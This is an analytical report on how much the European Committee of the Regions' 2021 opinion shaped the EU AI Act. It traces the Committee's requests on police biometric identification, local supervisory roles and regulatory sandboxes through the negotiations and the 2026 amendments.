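# How far the European Committee of the Regions shaped the EU AI Act

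## The Committee's opinion and how it entered the making of the Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a small number of uses, sets strict requirements for a longer list of uses it classes as high-risk, and imposes few or no requirements on the rest. The law binds public bodies as well as companies, including local and regional governments. A municipality that uses software to decide who receives social assistance, for instance, is using a high-risk AI system and therefore has legal duties under the Act. The European Committee of the Regions (the Committee), the EU body through which local and regional politicians comment on draft laws, adopted an opinion on the draft AI Act on 2 December 2021. It is fairly easy to establish how much of that opinion is reflected in the final law, but harder to establish whether the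 Committee was responsible.

The Committee only advises. Its 329 members, who include mayors, councillors and regional ministers, meet in plenary session several times a year but have no vote on EU law. The Act went through the ordinary legislative procedure, in which the European Commission proposes a law and the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union must both approve the same text. Citizens elect the Parliament directly, and the Council is made up of ministers from national governments. Both may draw on the Committee's opinions, but they don't have to explain why if they ignore them.

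The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, published on 21 April 2021, sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. For high-risk systems, most duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Other duties fall on the person or body that uses the system professionally, called the "user" in the proposal and the opinion and the "deployer" in the final Act. Local authorities are mostly deployers, since private companies design the great majority of the systems they run.

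Three years of negotiation followed. The governments in the Council agreed their common position, known as a general approach, on 6 December 2022, and Parliament endorsed its own position on 14 June 2023. The two institutions then negotiated in closed meetings with the Commission, known as trilogues, and reached a deal on 9 December 2023. Parliament approved the result on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, according to a chronology by European Sources Online, an information service on the EU. The Act appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, on 12 July and entered into force on 1 August 2024.

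Parliament and Council have since amended the Act once, through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), in force since 27 July 2026. It postpones the obligations for high-risk systems and adds a new ban, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In 2021, though, the Committee was trying to shape what became the 2024 text.

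### An optional consultation

The EU treaties require the Commission, Parliament and Council to consult the Committee in some fields of law, as the European Commission and European Committee of the Regions' *Protocol on cooperation* confirms. The AI Act fell outside those fields.

In note 9661/21 of 15 June 2021, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the General Secretariat of the Council of the European Union suggested to the member states' ambassadors in Brussels that the Committee of the Regions be asked for an opinion. The proposal rested on two treaty articles, one on data protection and one on the internal market. These require Parliament and the Council to consult the European Economic and Social Committee, the advisory body of employers, trade unions and other organised interests, but do not mention the Committee of the Regions, so its opinion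 was "in principle" not required. The Secretariat suggested requesting one because of the subject and the possible impact on public and private entities "also on sub-national level". The Austrian Parliament (2021) lists the note for the ambassadors' meeting of 23 June, and the referral to the Committee is dated 24 June.

Officials in the Council had thus noticed, nearly six months before the opinion, that the law would affect local government. A footnote limits the note to the question of whom to consult and excludes any view on the substance, so the note is weak evidence of sympathy.

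The Committee acted before the Council consulted it. According to the procedure table at the end of the opinion, the European Committee of the Regions' *European approach to artificial intelligence* (2021), the Committee's Bureau (its steering body) took its decision on 4 May 2021, thirteen days after the proposal came out and seven weeks before the referral. The Committee's commission for social policy, education, employment, research and culture discussed the subject on 23 June, the day of the ambassadors' meeting, and approved a draft by majority on 1 October. The plenary adopted the opinion on 2 December. The rapporteur, the member in charge of drafting, was Guido Rink, a social democrat on the executive council of the Dutch municipality of Emmen. The table classes the text as an own-initiative opinion, so the Committee would probably have produced it without any request from the Council.

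The Committee had first made its main request before the Act was proposed, in its response to the Commission's White Paper on AI. The factsheet on this earlier opinion, the European Committee of the Regions' *Artificial Intelligence*, lists among its aims a reference to local and regional authorities in the future legal framework. The Committee wanted the law to recognise their role in raising awareness, mobilising stakeholders, protecting citizens' rights and advising the national authorities. The Commission then wrote a proposal without such a reference, and the Committee repeated the aim almost word for word in its factsheet on the 2021 opinion. The request had therefore already failed once, at the stage when it would have been easiest to grant because a single institution was drafting the text.

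### What the opinion asked for

The Committee's main complaint is that the proposal does not mention local and regional authorities, although its rules would apply to public as well as private bodies. To address this and many other issues, the Committee drafted 31 amendments: 15 to the recitals (the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law), 14 to the articles and two to the annexes. Each shows the Commission's wording beside the Committee's and gives a short reason for the change. Several would give local and regional authorities a role. They would be consulted before the police use real-time remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance as they pass, for example by live facial recognition. Member states could entrust them with supervision, which the proposal left to national competent authorities, the bodies each state names to apply and enforce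 the law. They could also attend meetings of the AI Board, where representatives of the member states advise on applying the law. Many other amendments are not specific to local or regional government and concern openness towards the people whom AI systems affect, human control over decisions, discrimination and social scoring. The opinion also makes 25 policy recommendations, which range from public information campaigns to clearer conditions for regulatory sandboxes, the supervised schemes in which companies develop or test an AI system with an authority's guidance before release.

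The Committee did not object to the law as such. In its last recommendation, it found that the proposal respected subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member states, at national, regional or local level, cannot achieve the aim well enough alone. It considered the added value of EU action clear and noted that no national parliament had lodged a formal objection by the deadline of 2 September 2021. This was a real concession from a body of regional politicians, because the Committee's one hard power under the treaties is to ask the EU's Court of Justice to annul a law that breaches subsidiarity. That power covers only laws on which the treaties require the Committee to be consulted. The AI Act was not one of them, so the Committee could influence it only by persuasion.

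Rink was accordingly friendly to the Act in public. In the European Committee of the Regions' press release on the opinion, he called it "in principle a useful tool" against fragmented national rules, but insisted on proper consultation of local and regional authorities over high-risk systems and much stronger safeguards against social scoring by public authorities. In the same release, the Committee worried about administrative burdens on small firms and local authorities. That concern is in some tension with its amendments, a number of which would have added to the paperwork of those same bodies. The clearest example is the amendment requiring every user of a high-risk system to carry out an ethical assessment before putting it into service.

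### What came back

The Commission's reaction would normally appear in its follow-up report, the published reply to the opinions of each plenary session. The 109th report, for October 2023 (European Commission), and the 113th, for June 2024 (European Commission, 2024), each run to more than 70 pages and name the Commission department responsible for each opinion. The report covering December 2021 was not found in searches. Its absence is not evidence that the Commission's reply was either favourable or unfavourable. Even a favourable reply would be limited evidence of the opinion's influence, because the Commission takes part in trilogues but has no vote on the final text.

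The European Committee of the Regions gave its own account of its impact in a short factsheet, *Europese aanpak van kunstmatige intelligentie*, which is mostly in English despite its Dutch title. The latest event in it is dated 13 January 2022, and it describes Parliament's programme for 2022 as a plan, so the Committee was probably writing only weeks after the plenary vote, long before the general approach.

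Most of the credit the Committee claims concerns AIDA, Parliament's special committee on artificial intelligence in a digital age. The Committee reports that AIDA's rapporteur acknowledged the importance of issues the opinion had raised, particularly how to build an "ecosystem of AI excellence". He said European success depended on digital infrastructure (broadband, 5G, quantum computing) and on teaching digital skills at all stages of education and employment. Both points were "in line with" the Committee's political work and went into the road map that AIDA adopted on 13 January.

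This is thin evidence of influence on the Act, partly because AIDA did not legislate. It studied AI policy in general, while Parliament's committees on the internal market and on civil liberties handled the law. The themes also match the opinion poorly. The opinion contains nothing about broadband roll-out, 5G or quantum computing, and it mentions telecommunications only as infrastructure that AI might endanger. On skills, it asks for information campaigns and for the training of local and regional authorities, rather than a programme for schools and workplaces. The phrase "in line with" also indicates only agreement, and two bodies could both want better broadband in 2022 without either having learned it from the other.

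The Committee also mentions that Parliament had called for a comprehensive legal framework for AI and cryptocurrencies. The Commission had already proposed the AI part of such a framework the previous April.

The Committee ends its account by saying that work "still needs to be done" so that the regulation explicitly allows regions and cities to take part in monitoring AI systems and to report on how the rules work in practice. This was the opinion's main request. Because the Committee had every reason to present itself as successful, this admission is more credible than the account's other claims. However, it reflects only the situation in early 2022, two years before negotiations ended.

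Every year the Committee's administration compiles a report on the impact of the Committee's opinions. The covering note to the European Committee of the Regions' *Impact of CoR opinions* (2024) describes the method as a thematic overview built on the "major achievements" that each of the Committee's commissions has identified. Because the commissions choose their own successes and have an interest in showing influence, the report can suggest cases worth checking but cannot show how often opinions have no effect.

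The preamble to the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) contains the line "Having regard to the opinion of the Committee of the Regions", with a footnote to the Official Journal of 28 February 2022. Similar lines cite the Economic and Social Committee and the European Central Bank. The citation proves only that the Committee was consulted, not that its ideas were adopted. The same line already appears in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a compromise draft of 29 November 2021, with blanks for the date and page in the footnote. The Committee adopted its opinion three days later. The amending regulation of 2026 uses the same formula to cite an opinion of 7 May 2026.

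In recital 8 of the Act, the legislators explicitly acknowledge a request: they write that the law protects ethical principles "as specifically requested by the European Parliament" and cite the resolution in a footnote. The "having regard" line does not state that they followed a request from the Committee.

### Telling influence from agreement

The governments were already rewriting the definition of AI, the list of bans and the list of high-risk uses when the Committee voted on its own versions of them. By 29 November, the Council's working party had met eight times on the proposal, and 18 member states had sent written comments. The Slovenian Presidency, the government then chairing the Council's meetings, used these comments and the Council's discussions to write the draft of that date, a first partial compromise on Articles 1 to 7 and the first three annexes.

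The opinion came early enough that it could still have influenced the Act. Only five of its 16 amendments to articles and annexes concern the parts that the Presidency had set out to redraft. The other eleven deal with later articles, on subjects such as transparency, human oversight and supervision, where the Council's work had barely begun. The Council's general approach was still a year away and Parliament's position eighteen months away. Both institutions therefore had time to consider the Committee's amendments, but many others also had time to make the same demands.

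A similarity between the opinion and the Act is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that the Committee influenced the Act, and the same three questions must be asked about each of the Committee's requests.

Any comparison of the final text with the Committee's request has to be strict about who must do what. If the Committee asked for a duty to consult local authorities, a clause that only allows a government to consult them is at best a partial match. A sentence in a recital is also weaker than a duty in an article.

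A match between the Committee's opinion and the final Act does not prove influence, because the proposal or someone else may already have included the same point. The Committee wanted telecommunications and internet infrastructure on the list of high-risk uses, and the final Act covers digital infrastructure. However, the Presidency's draft, which came three days before the opinion, already included digital infrastructure. Somebody in the Council could in theory have read the Committee's draft, which had been through its own commission by 1 October, but the Presidency names the governments' submissions and the Council's discussions as the basis of its text.

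A document could link the opinion to the Act, such as an amendment in Parliament that quotes the opinion, a Council paper that traces a wording to it, or a Commission reply that takes up one of its points. The Committee may also have had influence that no document records, because Rink raised its concerns in his contacts with the other institutions, and such conversations often go unrecorded. But where others had made the same demand and no document connects the Act with the opinion, the evidence supports only the conclusion that the Committee and the legislators agreed.

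## Real-time biometric identification by the police

Live facial recognition lets the police compare everyone who walks past a camera with a list of wanted or missing people. The proposal banned the police from doing this in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions. The Committee accepted the exceptions but wanted local and regional authorities to have a say before the police relied on one. This was its most concrete request for a local role, so it is fairly easy to follow through the negotiations.

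### The proposal and the Committee's changes

The Commission would have allowed live identification only where strictly necessary for one of three purposes. The police could use it to search for specific potential victims of crime, such as missing children. They could use it to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety. They could also use it to look for suspects in any of the 32 kinds of offence on the European arrest warrant list, if the maximum sentence was at least three years.

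A member state first had to pass a law permitting such use, and that law could permit less than the proposal did. A court or an independent administrative authority had to authorise each use in advance. In urgent cases, however, the police could start without authorisation and request it "only during or after the use". The article set no deadline, although, according to a recital, the police should apply as soon as possible and explain the delay.

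The European Committee of the Regions rewrote the list of banned practices in its amendment 17 but did not change the wording of the three exceptions. The same amendment changed the bans on manipulation and social scoring, so the Committee had clearly gone through the list and was willing to accept limited police use.

The Committee proposed changes to the conditions for using live identification. Amendment 3, to a recital, called for "stringent" instead of "appropriate" limits in time and space, and for the relevant local and regional authorities to be consulted before any use. Amendment 18 made this consultation a duty by adding it to Article 5. Any national law that permitted live identification would have to set out how those authorities would be informed and consulted beforehand. If there was no time to consult the local or regional authority, it would be notified immediately instead.

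Amendment 4, on the recital about authorisation, had a more mixed effect. The Committee wanted the police to keep every use to the absolute minimum, whereas the Commission had asked for this only in urgent cases. It also deleted a phrase that let the police themselves specify some of the safeguards for an urgent use. But its redraft dropped the police's duty to explain why they had not applied for authorisation earlier. The Committee didn't mention this change in its stated reason for the amendment, so it may have dropped the duty by accident.

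The Committee argued that local and regional authorities have "political and administrative responsibility for managing and monitoring public spaces" and should therefore be involved when the police use real-time biometric identification there. This argument is reasonable for a square or a park, where a city issues the permits and answers to residents for what happens. It is weaker when the police are looking for one suspect, because a city government can add little to an assessment of the evidence, and each extra person who knows makes a leak more likely. The Committee did not discuss confidentiality. It also did not propose a veto, so the police could have gone ahead over a mayor's objections. Its press release, *Artificial intelligence in EU*, went further than the amendments and said that local and regional authorities should "always" be consulted, with no exception for urgent cases.

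### Between a full ban and wider exceptions

Others had been demanding much more than consultation for months. On the eve of the proposal, 40 members of the European Parliament called for a ban on facial recognition and other biometrics in public spaces, according to *EU restricts law enforcement use of public biometrics with new AI rules*, a report on the industry news site Biometric Update. Supporters of the Reclaim Your Face campaign and the Greens also wanted a total ban, according to European Law Blog's *Pre-Market Requirements, Prior Authorisation and Lex Specialis* (2021), published that May. In June the EU's data protection authorities, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, issued a joint opinion calling for a general ban on automated recognition of people in public spaces. In August the digital rights network EDRi (2021) sent the Commission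 a submission on the proposal that cited its own paper "Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance". The Supervisor's office was still arguing for the removal of the exemptions in November, according to Biometric Update's *Public surveillance biometrics in Europe could be crushed*. The Committee kept the exceptions, which put its position closer to the Commission's than to any of these critics'.

Unlike the critics, the governments favoured wider exceptions to the ban. Under the general approach of the Council of the European Union (2022), a threat no longer had to be imminent and could be to health or critical infrastructure. The police could also pursue suspects in offences outside the arrest warrant list if the maximum sentence was at least five years. The Council was somewhat stricter than the Commission on urgent cases, because the police would have to request authorisation while the system was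 still in use and stop at once if the request was rejected. Its version of Article 5 gave local and regional authorities no role.

Some of the pressure for wider exceptions to the limits on biometric identification apparently came from the German interior ministry. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch reported this in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Council's general approach on the AI Act provides for wide-ranging exemptions*. It relied on unnamed sources in government and parliament, so the claim is hard to check, but the Council's text clearly shows that the governments collectively wanted wider exceptions.

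The European Parliament took up the critics' demand in its amendments of June 2023, which deleted all three exceptions and extended the ban to everyone, not just the police. The whole package passed by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the legislative file of the European Parliament and Council of the European Union.

Parliament's amendments left no police use to authorise, so Parliament also deleted the paragraph on national laws, where the Committee had proposed adding a duty to consult local authorities. Parliament and the Council therefore both entered the trilogue with versions of Article 5 that did not include this duty. Parliament was more likely than the Council to support a request to restrain the police, but its negotiators had to defend the much larger demand for a full ban.

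By November, Parliament was seriously considering allowing limited police use in exchange for concessions elsewhere, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*, which drew on reporting by the news outlet Euractiv. The deal reached in December, after three days of talks, fell short of the full ban, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light*.

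### What Article 5 now requires

The final provision is Article 5(1)(h), with the conditions in Article 5(2) to 5(7). In the text of the Act published by the Council of the European Union (2024), the police may again use live identification for three purposes, most of them narrower than in the proposal:

- to search for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
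- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, whether present or foreseeable;
- to locate or identify a suspect in an offence on a shorter list annexed to the Act, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically targeting. They must consider how serious the harm would be without the system and how its use would affect the rights of everyone concerned. Before they obtain authorisation, they must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system in an EU database. In an urgent case they may register it later, but Article 5 has no similar exception for the assessment.

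The police need authorisation for each use from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. That body may grant it only if objective evidence or clear indications show that the use is necessary and proportionate, and it must check that the use is limited to the period, area and people strictly necessary. If the case is too urgent to wait, the police may start first but must apply without undue delay and within 24 hours. If the body refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. Even with authorisation, nobody may take a decision with adverse legal effects on a person solely because the system produced a match.

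The police must also report each use to the market surveillance authority, which checks that AI systems comply with the Act, and to the national data protection authority. These notifications leave out sensitive operational data. Both authorities send the Commission annual reports, which include the number of authorisation requests decided and their results, and the Commission publishes its own annual reports based on aggregated figures. Article 5 gives local and regional governments no right to be notified or consulted.

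The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, bans AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, but it does not change the rules on real-time biometric identification in Article 5(1)(h) and 5(2) to 5(7). It makes the impact assessment slightly easier, because the police may now reuse relevant parts of an assessment they have already made under data protection law.

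### A city festival

Suppose the police have evidence that a man they suspect of planning a terrorist attack will attend a weekend festival on a city's main square. They want to use live facial recognition at the entrances to find him, and the country's law permits it. The example involves a specific suspect because scanning the crowd for possible troublemakers would not fit any of the purposes permitted in the proposal, the opinion or the Act. The table shows what the mayor would be entitled to learn.

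| | Proposal | Opinion | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence arrives two weeks before | Nothing | The plan, through consultation before the cameras go live | Nothing |
| Evidence arrives on the night | Nothing | That the police are using the system, through immediate notice | Nothing |
| After the festival | Nothing | Nothing further | Aggregated figures in the Commission's annual report |

More people would know about the operation under the Act than under the proposal, since the police must notify the two supervisory authorities as well as apply for authorisation. But the mayor could not find it in the EU database, because the Act puts police entries in a section closed to the public. The 24-hour limit would be of little help to anyone in the square that night, since a concert could be over before the police had to send their application.

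The opinion would have guaranteed the mayor less than the table suggests. In urgent cases, amendment 18 required notice to "the local or regional authority concerned", so the police might have met the requirement by notifying only the regional government. If the police had filmed the festival and run the software on the recordings the next day, the Committee's consultation duty would not have applied. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that the Act also treats such retrospective identification separately from live identification.

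Many mayors would hear about the plan anyway, because police and city officials prepare large events together. In the Netherlands, where Rink held office, the mayor also has authority over the police in matters of public order. But these mayors would learn of the cameras through national law or good relations with the police chief, not through the AI Act.

### Who tightened the rules

The Committee's request on consultation and notice fails the first of the three tests, which compares who must do what. The police must report each use, as the Committee wanted, but to supervisory authorities, which are not responsible for managing the square. The recital on authorisation is further evidence that the Committee's wording was not adopted, because the legislators kept the Commission's approach on both points that the Committee had tried to change. In the final version, the "absolute minimum" rule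 still applies only to urgent cases, and the police may still specify some safeguards themselves.

The limits on time and place match the Committee's demand more closely. The proposal's "appropriate" limits have become limits to what is "strictly necessary", which is roughly what the Committee meant by "stringent". The second test, whether others had already made the demand, counts against the Committee, because everyone who wanted a full ban wanted at least this much restraint, and several of them had made their case before December 2021.

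Most of the safeguards were added after the Council's general approach. Its version of Article 5 contained no impact assessment, registration, 24-hour limit, deletion of data, notification of each use or annual reports, all of which are in the final article. The most likely explanation is that the governments conceded them to get Parliament to give up its ban, which followed the line of the data protection authorities and the campaigners. This is an inference, but it fits the sequence of texts and the reports of a trade-off. The Committee is unlikely to have had the same influence. It had accepted the exceptions from the start, so a government defending police use could have cited its opinion as easily as an opponent could.

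The third test is whether a document connects the opinion to the Act. Neither the Council's version of Article 5 nor Parliament's amendments to the article attribute any wording to the Committee.

A national parliament could still oblige the police to consult the mayor before using live identification, because each member state that wants to allow the practice must write its own detailed rules and Article 5(5) expressly permits stricter laws. But the proposal had already left the detailed rules to national law, and the Committee wanted to make consultation compulsory because a national government might not choose to require it. It is unclear whether any member state had introduced such a duty by late 2026. Governments must send their rules on live identification to the Commission within 30 days of adopting them, so those notifications are the best place to look.

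## Local and regional authorities in supervision and regulatory sandboxes

The Committee wanted local and regional authorities to have a permanent role in enforcing the Act, in addition to occasional consultation with mayors over police cameras. Six of its 31 amendments and one recommendation had this aim. None of the corresponding provisions in the final Act names these authorities, although most leave some room to involve them.

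### Who enforces the Act

Member states do most of the enforcement through their national competent authorities. Each state must name at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the organisations that test certain high-risk systems before release. The AI Board helps coordinate these authorities.

During the negotiations, the legislators added three bodies to the proposal. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models, the large models on which companies build chatbots and many other products. An advisory forum represents outside interests, and a scientific panel of independent experts helps the AI Office and the national authorities with technical questions.

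Local government has no reserved seat on the forum or the panel. The Commission chooses the forum's members from industry, start-ups, small firms, civil society and academia. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity are permanent members, as are three European standards organisations. The Act does not present its list of interests as complete, so the Commission could probably appoint an association of cities, but it does not have to. A regional official could join the scientific panel only as an independent expert.

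Local governments may therefore have trouble getting their experience to the people who can change the rules. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) models how such experience reaches the Commission. Developers and users of AI systems, including public institutions, are at the bottom, and their work produces the evidence. National authorities, the Board and the advisory forum collect and filter it, and the Commission at the top can use it to adapt the rules. In this model, a town that discovers errors in its benefits software has useful evidence but depends on others to pass it on.

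### The requests on supervision

The table compares the Committee's requests with the final Act.

| Request | Final Act | Local and regional authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory or enforcement tasks where the member state sees fit (amendments 13 and 28) | Article 70 and recital 153: a state may appoint any kind of public entity | Allowed, not named |
| Invitations to AI Board meetings (amendment 26) | Article 65: the Board may invite other national and EU authorities, bodies or experts | Allowed, not named |
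| A share in the expertise that the Board collects (amendment 27) | Article 66: the Board shares expertise among member states | Left out |
| Access to documentation for those that supervise fundamental rights law (amendment 14) | Article 77: access for "national public authorities or bodies" | Not named, probably allowed |
| Power to draw up codes of conduct (amendment 29) | Article 95: providers, deployers and their organisations may do so | Allowed, not named |
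| A formal part in the Commission's evaluation of the law (recommendation 21) | Article 112: the Commission considers "other relevant bodies or sources" | Informal contribution allowed, not named |

Recital 153 grants most of the legal substance of the European Committee of the Regions' most ambitious request, which was for supervisory tasks (amendments 13 and 28). Member states may appoint any kind of public entity as a national competent authority, in line with their own organisation and needs, so a government could choose a regional ministry or a municipal inspectorate. Article 70(1), which activeMind.legal's *Article 70* reproduces, also lets it divide the tasks among several authorities. The Committee's amendments would likewise have left the decision to each state.

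National governments could probably have given local and regional authorities a supervisory role under the proposal anyway. It required each state to "establish or designate" its authorities without specifying the level of government. It also relied on the EU's existing system of market surveillance for products, and in Germany the federal states already carry out most of those checks. EU law generally lets each country decide which of its bodies apply EU rules. The Committee's amendment would therefore have made an existing option explicit, and the recital does so in vaguer words.

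The Council's general approach already contained the sentence about public entities and the permission to divide the tasks, but Parliament wanted a single supervisory authority in each state. The Committee's opinion was a year old when the governments agreed their text, so it could have influenced them. However, they had an obvious reason of their own to keep the choice open, and their wording does not resemble the Committee's.

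The Committee also argued that local and regional authorities would need support and training to do this work. Article 70 requires states to give their competent authorities enough money and staff, with expertise in fields such as AI, data protection and cybersecurity. A town benefits from this only if the state has appointed it as a competent authority, and few small towns could recruit such staff.

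Competent authorities must also act independently and impartially, but a city that supervised its own use of AI to decide on social assistance would have a conflict of interest. It would at least have to separate its inspectors from the departments that use the software. In amendment 28, the Committee kept the proposal's impartiality requirement without explaining how a city would meet it.

It is unclear whether any member state had given a local or regional government supervisory tasks by late 2026. Many had not settled their national arrangements. As of 17 June 2026, according to the information site artificialintelligenceact.eu, the choice of competent authorities was clear in nine states, partly clear in twelve and unclear in six.

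### Meetings, documents, codes and evaluation

The sentence on invitations to the AI Board is the best evidence that the legislators did not follow the Committee's drafting. The proposal allowed the Board to invite "other national authorities", which the Committee's amendment 26 would have changed to "national, regional and local authorities". The legislators instead widened the sentence to cover "other national and Union authorities, bodies or experts", according to activeMind.legal's *Article 65*. The practical loss is small, because the Board can still invite a city's AI specialist as an expert, and the amendment would not have guaranteed an invitation.

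Amendment 14 concerned only local or regional authorities that supervise fundamental rights law, such as a regional equality body, and it changed only a recital. Article 77 refers to "national" bodies, but recital 153 suggests that this word can cover any public body in a member state, and each state draws up its own list. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union changed the procedure in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Listed bodies now request documents through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay.

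The Committee got nearly everything it wanted on codes of conduct. It had asked for authorities to be able to write codes for AI systems they "develop or use". The proposal let providers draw up codes, and Article 95 adds deployers, which can include public authorities. A city or a national association of municipalities can therefore write a code for the systems it uses. This matters little, though, because the codes are voluntary and a city hardly needed permission from EU law to adopt one.

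The Committee did, however, want to contribute formally to the Commission's evaluation. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1689* (2024) lists the main reviews under Article 112, which fall due in August 2028, 2029 and 2031. The Commission must take into account the findings of the Board, Parliament, the Council and "other relevant bodies or sources". The proposal already contained this wording when the Committee called for a formal contribution. It allows the Committee to submit a report, but anybody else may do the same. The Commission must report on its 2031 assessment of enforcement to Parliament, the Council and the European Economic and Social Committee, but need not report to the Committee of the Regions.

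Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission, when it writes guidelines on applying the law, to pay particular attention to the needs of "local public authorities", small firms and the sectors most affected. The proposal had no such article. The Committee had warned that a "one-size-fits-all" approach might not suit local and regional authorities, but it was discussing the assessment of high-risk systems before release, so its warning corresponds only loosely to Article 96. The article also does not mention regions, and it treats local authorities as bodies that need help with the rules, whereas the Committee's amendments would also have had them help to enforce the rules.

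### Regulatory sandboxes

Before a company brings an AI system into a regulatory sandbox, it agrees with the authority on a plan for a limited period of testing. The authority gives guidance on the law while the company trains and tests the system, sometimes in real conditions. At the end, the authority writes a report that can help the company show compliance. A company that follows the plan and the guidance in good faith does not risk administrative fines under the Act, but it remains liable for any damage it causes.

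Regulatory sandboxes come from finance. Britain's financial regulator opened the first one in 2016, and more than 70 jurisdictions have since adopted the model, according to Deckenbrunnen and colleagues. They describe the AI Act as the first law to require EU member states to set up sandboxes.

The Committee proposed no amendments to the sandbox articles. In recommendation 22 it asked for "the right legal, methodological and ethical conditions" and for clear criteria for admitting companies. Only the request for criteria is specific enough to check, since almost any set of rules could satisfy the request for the right conditions.

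The final Act requires the European Commission to adopt implementing acts (detailed rules under an existing law) that set common principles on eligibility and selection for regulatory sandboxes, according to the 2024 wording reproduced in the Commission's *Article 58*. The criteria must be transparent and fair, and authorities must answer applicants within three months. Small firms normally take part free of charge.

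The Committee's request for criteria does not show influence, because the Commission's proposal already provided for implementing acts on eligibility, application and selection, although the Committee may have wanted the criteria in the law itself. In April 2026, more than four years after the opinion, the Commission had still not adopted any implementing acts on sandboxes, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026).

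### The option of a local sandbox

Article 57 requires each member state to have at least one sandbox at national level, alone or jointly with other states. Article 57(2), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57*, also allows additional sandboxes "at regional or local level". This is the most visible reference to local and regional government in the Act's rules on sandboxes, but it does not by itself show that the Committee influenced the text.

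The option of setting up regional or local sandboxes appears to have come from Parliament. The proposal and the general approach let states decide whether to have a sandbox and had no clause on local ones. Parliament's amendments of June 2023 made one national sandbox compulsory and allowed additional ones "at regional or local levels", which is almost the wording of the final Act. It is unclear who in Parliament first suggested this. The Committee's opinion is an unlikely source, since it did not ask for local sandboxes and its recommendation on sandboxes did not mention local government.

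Article 57(2) also gives cities less freedom than it seems to, because the Act defines a sandbox as a framework that a competent authority sets up. A city that wants a sandbox must therefore persuade a competent authority to set one up, or persuade the national government to appoint the city as a competent authority.

Under Article 58, a provider may apply to a regulatory sandbox jointly with a future deployer. For example, a small company could apply with a town that wants to try out its software for helping to decide who receives social assistance. This partly addresses another of the Committee's concerns. In recommendation 7, it had asked for clearer definitions of "provider" and "user" where companies, researchers, public authorities and residents test AI together in "living labs". The joint application gives the town a recognised place in the test, but the competent authority still supervises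 the test.

The European Parliamentary Research Service warns that some authorities may receive more resources than others and that companies might choose the less strict sandboxes. Local sandboxes could make this worse by giving companies more options, unless common rules keep the standards similar. This is a good reason for the clear criteria the Committee wanted, although the Committee did not make this argument itself.

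### What changed in 2026

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, citing delays in naming national authorities as one of its reasons. It also announced an EU-level sandbox that the AI Office would set up from 2028. The European Parliament and the Council made this sandbox optional when they adopted the law in July 2026. They also gave member states an extra year, until 2 August 2027, to get their national sandboxes running, and told the Commission to include rules on governance and coordination in its implementing acts. Regional or local sandboxes are still an option, as ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* shows.

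The amendment moves some supervision further from local government. With some exceptions, the AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If a town uses such a chatbot, the AI Office supervises the company, while national authorities continue to supervise the town as deployer. A national government could still assign a regional body to check the town's use of the chatbot, but not to check the company.

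Local authorities may also acquire a new duty. Member states can now allow companies to test AI in products such as motor vehicles in real conditions outside a sandbox. A state that does so must ensure that the public authorities responsible for the relevant infrastructure cooperate and remove practical obstacles, including those to physical access. This probably applies to cities that manage their own streets. The new article does not give them a right to be consulted before the tests begin.

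The amended Article 4 requires the Commission and the member states to help deployers teach their staff about AI. Municipalities can benefit from this support, which the Committee had asked for in 2021. However, the article singles out small and medium-sized companies, not local authorities.

### The Committee's later requests

Since the Act's adoption, the Committee has asked mainly for help in applying it. In its November 2024 opinion, *Challenges and opportunities of artificial intelligence in the public sector*, it welcomed the law but wanted guidelines for regional and local governments. It also called for EU-level sandboxes, regular monitoring of how local and regional authorities use AI, and a European system to certify AI tools for public administrations. National authorities and the AI Office would manage the certification together. The Committee did not repeat its request for supervisory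 or enforcement tasks.

The recommendations in this opinion went before the Council's working party on telecommunications in January 2025, at the invitation of the Polish presidency, according to the European Committee of the Regions' *Dirbtinio intelekto keliami iššūkiai ir galimybės viešajame sektoriuje*, a factsheet on the opinion's impact. The factsheet reports that the recommendations agreed with those of the Commission's research centre, but it does not identify any resulting change to the law.

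In December 2025 the Committee was still asking for guidelines. In its *AI Continent Action Plan* (2026), the Committee also asked for the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help service, to treat local and regional administrations as a priority group and to operate in all EU languages. The Commission's November 2025 proposal had listed a dozen sets of guidelines in preparation, none specifically for local or regional authorities. Article 96 requires the Commission to consider these authorities' needs, but not to write separate guidance for them.

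The Committee also asked to be more involved in monitoring, and its requests on sandboxes became more specific. It now wanted networks of sandboxes across regions and dedicated "urban sandboxes" where cities could test AI safely. Article 57(2) already lets member states open sandboxes for their cities, but the Act does not guarantee the EU support that the Committee requested for opening them.

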